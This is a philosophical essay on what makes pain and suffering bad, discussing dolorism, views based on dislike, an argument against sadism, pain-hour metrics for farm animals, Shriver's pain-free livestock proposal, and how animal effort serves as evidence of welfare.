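These cases support the conclusion about unpleasantness, but they don't show that nothing else about a pain matters. In *Pain's Evils*, Swenson (2009) thinks philosophers have wrongly assumed that only a sensation that hurts matters in a pain. For example, ten years of back pain may make someone lose her job and most of her friends, and a list of how bad each moment felt would leave that out. But those losses are effects of the pain, and the argument is about what is bad in the pain itself.

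### How it feels, or whether the person dislikes it

The simplest explanation of why unpleasantness is bad is that it feels bad, with no further reason needed. The Blog of the APA's *Why is Pain Bad?* (2025) calls this view dolorism, by analogy with hedonism. Bain's *Why Take Painkillers?* (2017) similarly argues that unpleasantness is bad in itself, not only because of its effects. Someone with a headache has a good reason to take a painkiller even if the headache isn't stopping her from doing anything.

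Other philosophers think pain is bad because the person dislikes it. Hawkins counts Derek Parfit and Christine Korsgaard among those persuaded that pains have no feeling in common. If they are right, a shared feeling can't be what makes pains bad.

In *On What Matters*, Parfit argued that it is bad to have a sensation one dislikes at the time, but that the sensation is never bad by itself. He didn't think such dislikes were right or wrong. For example, people who can't bear the feel of velvet aren't mistaken, but touching it is bad for them.

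In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard describes pain as the perception of a reason, and she thinks a painful sensation is one we are inclined to fight. An animal with its leg in a trap has a reason to get free, and its pain is how it perceives that reason. Her account works well for the trap but less well for pain from a damaged nerve, which can be terrible even though the person has nothing to escape from. Korsgaard could say that the person also has a reason to get rid of the pain, but then the pain seems bad in itself, as Bain thinks.

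Hawkins objects that views based on dislike have trouble explaining why pain is bad for newborns. Newborns plainly feel pain, and it would be bizarre to deny that this is bad for them. But she cites evidence that babies begin to develop concepts at around three months, and before then they may not have attitudes towards their own sensations. Defenders can reply that disliking something doesn't take much thought. Hawkins answers that the idea that attitudes make things good or bad is plausible only because we have in mind fairly sophisticated attitudes, which shape how a person thinks about a thing and responds to it. Someone's attitude to her career may be that sophisticated, but the kind of dislike Parfit describes, directed at a sensation, seems simple enough for a baby to have.

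Pains that people enjoy are a harder problem for the view that pain is bad because of how it feels. Hawkins borrows an example from the philosopher Gwen Bradford, in which someone enjoys the way an hour-long massage hurts. The pain keeps increasing, but her enjoyment stays the same. If the pain were bad and her enjoyment merely outweighed it, the massage would become slightly less good for her every minute. Bradford and Hawkins both think this description is wrong.

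Hawkins therefore combines the two views. Pain is bad by default because of how it feels, but enjoying or valuing it cancels the badness.

| Experience | Bad because of how it feels | Bad because the person dislikes it | Hawkins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A burn that the cook hates | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| A pinprick in asymbolia | Not bad, if it isn't unpleasant | Not bad | Not bad |
| A newborn's pain | Bad | Bad only if the newborn can dislike it | Bad |
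| An unpleasant ache that someone neither likes nor dislikes | Bad | Not bad | Bad |
| A massage whose painfulness someone enjoys | Bad to some extent | Not bad | Good |

Hawkins's account has the awkward consequence that the worst pain imaginable would be good for someone who enjoyed it, though she doubts that any real person could. Her account may also be more complicated than it needs to be. She follows Bradford in thinking that people enjoy the unpleasantness of the massage itself, but perhaps the ache stops being unpleasant when they enjoy it. If so, the view that pain is bad because of how it feels gives the right answer without appealing to attitudes.

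Another possible explanation is that unpleasant pain is bad because it seizes our attention, as when a toothache makes it hard to read a book or follow a conversation. But pleasure can seize attention too, as Minsky pointed out. *How the Attention-Demandingness of Pain Favors Felt-Quality Accounts* uses attention only as evidence about what makes an experience a pain. It argues that a shared feeling can explain why pains are hard to ignore, whereas dislike can't, because people also dislike sensations that they find easy to ignore.

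That is some evidence for a shared feeling, but it doesn't yet explain why pain is bad. The feature of a toothache that interrupts someone's reading could differ from the feature that makes the toothache bad for her. In *Pain Intensities*, Soland uses salience, or how much something stands out, to explain how intense a pain feels. If Soland is right, the pull on attention may have more to do with the sensory side of pain than with its unpleasantness.

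### From one person's suffering to everyone's

All these explanations concern what makes pain bad for the person who has it. A sadist like the Roman emperor Caligula could agree that torture is bad for his victims and enjoy it all the more. According to a recent argument, he could do so only because he didn't fully understand what he was enjoying.

The argument treats suffering as a whole experience with a certain overall degree of emotional unpleasantness. Someone who hears a cruel remark about her hair while eating a lollipop has a slightly less unpleasant experience than she would without the lollipop. The steps are:

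1. To value something for itself, a person must be able to feel positive about it while fully aware of what it is. If it is an experience, she must be able to feel positive about it while having it.
2. Someone who felt positive about her suffering while having it would feel better overall, so she would no longer be having the experience she set out to value. The argument says the same about feeling neutral.
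3. So if she takes any attitude to her own suffering for itself, she can only be against it. Being against it doesn't change the experience, because suffering already includes an aversion to itself.
4. To fully understand that someone else is suffering, a person has to remember or imagine the feeling vividly, as that other person's experience.
5. So anyone who fully understands someone else's suffering, and takes any attitude to it for itself, can only be against it.
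6. If everyone who fully understood something would be disposed to be against it, it is objectively bad.

The claim about neutrality is doubtful. Feeling pleased about a bad experience would plausibly make it less bad, but someone too exhausted to care either way may not be adding any feeling to it.

The claim about understanding is also easy to resist. Its defenders cite Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a colour scientist who has lived in a black-and-white room and then sees a blue sky. If she returned to the room and forgot how the sky looked, she would seem to understand blue less well until a vivid memory came back. That may be true, but a doctor who once broke her own leg seems to understand a patient's broken leg well enough while she calmly sets it. Caligula could imagine his victim's agony for a minute, then stop and enjoy the thought of it. The argument implies that he no longer fully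 understands the agony, but he might reply that he remembers it perfectly well.

Even while Caligula is imagining it, a bad feeling of his own spoils his pleasure. This shows that two feelings must affect each other when they mix in one mind. A moral sceptic could accept this and still deny that Caligula has any reason to care about his victim.

The argument also applies to pleasure, as its defenders accept. To fully understand Caligula's delight in torture, someone would have to share it, and while sharing it she could only favour it. The argument therefore implies that his delight is objectively good. Some utilitarians do think that a sadist's pleasure is good in itself and that the victim's pain outweighs it, but people who want an argument against sadism may find this one disappointing.

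Finally, the argument gives little support for the step from what everyone would be against to what is objectively bad, because it is aimed at sceptics who already accept that step. It is therefore more useful against those sceptics than as an explanation of why suffering is bad. That explanation still depends on the idea that suffering feels bad to the person who has it.

### Why deciding to bear a pain doesn't quieten it

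Suffering gives people reasons to act. A machinist who hits her thumb with a hammer has a reason to look after the thumb. But Fulkerson and Cohen, in *The Agony of Reason*, find it puzzling that suffering responds so little to a person's other reasons.

They compare two decisions. In one, you want to relax at the beach but also have a paper to finish. Once you choose the beach, you may still feel a slight pull towards the paper, but it no longer guides what you do. In the other, you are getting a vaccination and have to keep still for two minutes with a needle in your arm. If you move too much, the nurse has to start again. You are sure that the vaccine is worth the pain, but the pain keeps making you want to pull away, and you have to fight that urge the whole time.

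Fulkerson and Cohen don't think this is ordinary weakness of will, because the patient may succeed in keeping still. It isn't a reflex either, since people respond to pain flexibly and with partial control. They also mention the thermal grill, a set of alternating warm (about 40°C) and cool (about 20°C) bars. People can touch the bars one at a time to confirm they are harmless, but when they put a hand across several bars, it seems to burn so badly that they can't keep it there.

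The contrast between the beach and the needle may be partly due to timing, since the paper is due later while the needle is in your arm now. Someone who has firmly decided against dessert may still have to keep resisting the cake in front of her. Fulkerson and Cohen accept that compulsions work much like pain, and suggest that compulsion is a kind of suffering. That makes their claim about suffering harder to test, because they can count apparent counterexamples as suffering too.

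They set aside the question of what makes suffering bad, but their examples bear on it. If a patient agrees that an injection is worthwhile, the pain is still bad for her while it lasts. Her consent permits the nurse to cause the pain, but the nurse still has a reason to use a thinner needle.

Fulkerson and Cohen also think that the conflict between pain and reason can cause further suffering. A woman with nerve damage may know that her pain isn't a sign of danger, and still have to plan her clothes, meals and seat on the bus around it. They suggest that this helps explain why people with chronic pain often come to feel helpless. In one study they cite, depressive symptoms and the belief that the pain was permanent were the best predictors of chronic disability. This fits their suggestion, but the study doesn't show that the conflict caused the symptoms or the belief.

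### Whether suffering counts for more

When the cook lies awake, the throbbing in her hand and her worry both feel bad. On accounts like Massin's and Kauppinen's, the unpleasantness of the worry is what makes her suffer. It matters for the same reason the pain does. But once we have counted how bad each feels, we shouldn't add more just because we call the whole experience "suffering".

Someone who thinks that suffering counts for more has to explain what makes it worse. It might be the cook's loss of control over her thoughts. To test this, we can imagine two patients whose experiences are equally unpleasant and last equally long, but only one of them can step back from the pain. Many people would rather help the one who can't. But they may not be imagining equal unpleasantness, because being unable to step back from a pain usually makes it feel worse.

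The view that unpleasantness matters morally, even when the one feeling it doesn't reflect on it, is much more plausible than the view that only suffering matters. The difference between these views is most important for infants and animals. Cassell's account implies that newborns can't suffer. If that were true and only suffering mattered, operating on a newborn without an anaesthetic would be wrong only if it caused lasting harm, which almost nobody would accept. If unpleasantness matters in itself, newborns have as strong a claim to pain relief as adults do.

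Adults may still have worse experiences in some situations. Fulkerson and Cohen think that animals that reason less than we do probably don't have the conflict between pain and reason, so a dog with nerve damage would be spared the distress of knowing that its pain is pointless. But they also mention that people can sometimes briefly suppress a pain by convincing themselves that it is good for them, and an adult in a doctor's office knows that the needle will come out in two minutes. A dog at the vet doesn't know that the pain is good for it or that it will end soon, so we can't assume that pain is worse for creatures that can think about it.

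### Counting hours of pain

The Welfare Footprint Institute estimates how long farm animals spend in pain under different conditions. Its *Frequently asked questions* defines "pain" as any state that feels bad. It counts hunger and heat stress as physical pain, and fear and boredom as psychological pain. This is closer to Bentham's use of the word than to the IASP definition.

The Welfare Footprint Institute explained in an earlier version of the same page why it avoids the word "suffering". It wants to measure mild states as well, whereas people often use "suffering" for severe states that come with fear, a lack of control or a threat to the sense of self. It also thinks nobody can yet determine objectively when an unpleasant state becomes suffering, so it leaves that judgement to the people who use its estimates. That version still described the institute's aim as preventing "animal suffering",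 which the current version changes to "animal pain".

The institute's researchers sort pain into four levels (Annoying, Hurtful, Disabling and Excruciating) and estimate the hours an average animal spends at each. For example, if a condition causes 10 hours of Disabling pain and affects 70% of a flock, the average bird has 7 hours of it. They don't combine the levels into one score because they know of no scientific way to decide how many hours of a milder pain equal an hour of a worse one. Someone comparing 1,000 hours of Hurtful pain with 5 hours of Disabling pain has to decide whether an hour of Disabling pain is more than 200 times as bad as an hour of Hurtful pain.

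"Pain" is a sensible choice of term, because researchers can count a chicken's broken leg without first deciding whether the chicken has a sense of self. The main drawback is that readers may not realise "hours of pain" can include boredom. The total can also exceed the number of hours the animal lived, because an hour with two problems counts as two hours.

The four levels partly restore the distinction between pain and suffering, however. The Welfare Footprint Institute's *Pain Intensity Categories* defines intensity as how unpleasant or aversive a state is. In practice, the researchers judge it largely by how much the state disrupts the animal's attention and normal activities. A Disabling pain takes priority over nearly everything else and prevents most enjoyment, which is close to what Minsky meant by suffering. The method therefore depends on more disruptive states feeling worse, which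 is probably true of most injuries, though not of mosquito bites.

### Livestock that wouldn't mind pain

If unpleasantness is what matters, one way to help farm animals would be to remove it and leave the sensation. The philosopher Adam Shriver proposed something like this in *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock* (2009). He argued that research on the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) and on genetically altered mice had brought it within reach. He thought that if factory farming is going to continue, it should at least use animals with less capacity to suffer.

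One objection to genetically changing pigs so that they suffer less is that it might not work. Rats with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) could still learn to avoid shocks, and Feinstein's patient was still emotionally aware of pain. A genetic change that made pigs less reactive might therefore leave them in more pain than they showed, and farmers would be less likely to notice.

Animals that didn't mind pain would probably injure themselves more. The argument about learning implies that they would learn less from pain, even if they could still feel where the damage was. Brand's patients often ignored warnings that didn't hurt. A pig that didn't mind a broken leg would probably keep walking on it and might die of an infection, so the farmer would have a financial reason to care.

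Shriver's proposal would also leave fear, boredom and frustration largely as they were. In the Welfare Footprint Institute's terms, it would reduce physical pain but not most psychological pain. A sow in a crate too narrow to turn around in would still suffer from confinement, even if her sore feet bothered her less. Engineers might eventually try to remove psychological pain too, but that might also remove much of the animal's capacity for enjoyment.

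Another worry is that farmers would take less care of animals that didn't seem to mind, and that the public would lose interest in reform. This is a good reason not to treat the proposal as a substitute for better conditions. It is a weaker objection to Shriver's own claim, which is about what to do if conditions aren't going to improve. If the animals would stay in the same crates either way, it is hard to see how keeping their pain would make them better off.

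Some people would still object that redesigning an animal to fit a cage is wrong, though they can't base this objection on how the animal feels. If they are right, something besides unpleasantness matters, such as whether an animal can live the kind of life natural for it. The nurse's choice between two patients doesn't rule this out, because both patients could go home afterwards and live as they liked.

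### What an animal's efforts reveal

Animals can't rate their pain, so researchers often measure how hard an animal will work to avoid something. Suppose a hen will push open a door weighted with up to one kilogram to get off a wire floor, and up to two kilograms to get away from another hen that pecks her. If she is equally hungry and rested each time and has learned where both doors lead, this is fairly good evidence that being pecked is worse for her than standing on wire. The evidence would be stronger if she still made the extra effort after dozens of trials, when the novelty had worn off.

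The hen's efforts, like the bumblebees' choices, show only how much she values one thing relative to another, so we can't use them to compare her with a cow. The Welfare Footprint Institute has an optional step for comparing species, in which researchers judge whether a species can reach the worst levels of human pain. They have to rely mainly on other evidence, such as what they know about the animal's brain.

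Effort is also no evidence of badness in something that feels nothing, such as a simple robot. We need a separate reason to think that hens have feelings before we can use the weight of the door to judge how strong those feelings are.

Even in animals that feel, effort can be out of proportion to how bad something is. If the man who is terrified of injections tries hard to avoid one, his efforts may be better evidence of how bad the waiting is than of how bad the needle is. Corns goes further in *Unpleasantness, Motivational Oomph, and Painfulness*, arguing that unpleasantness and motivational force can each occur without the other. If she is right, an animal might work hard to avoid something that doesn't feel bad, or do nothing about something that does.

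A lack of effort is usually weaker evidence than effort. The hen may not know that the door opens, she may be too ill to push it, or she may have given up trying, like Seligman's dogs. Prey animals are also less likely to show pain, so the Welfare Footprint Institute distinguishes how much a pain disrupts an animal's life from how much the animal shows it. If the hen stops pushing the door, a researcher should check whether she is still eating, preening and moving normally before concluding that the wire no longer bothers her.
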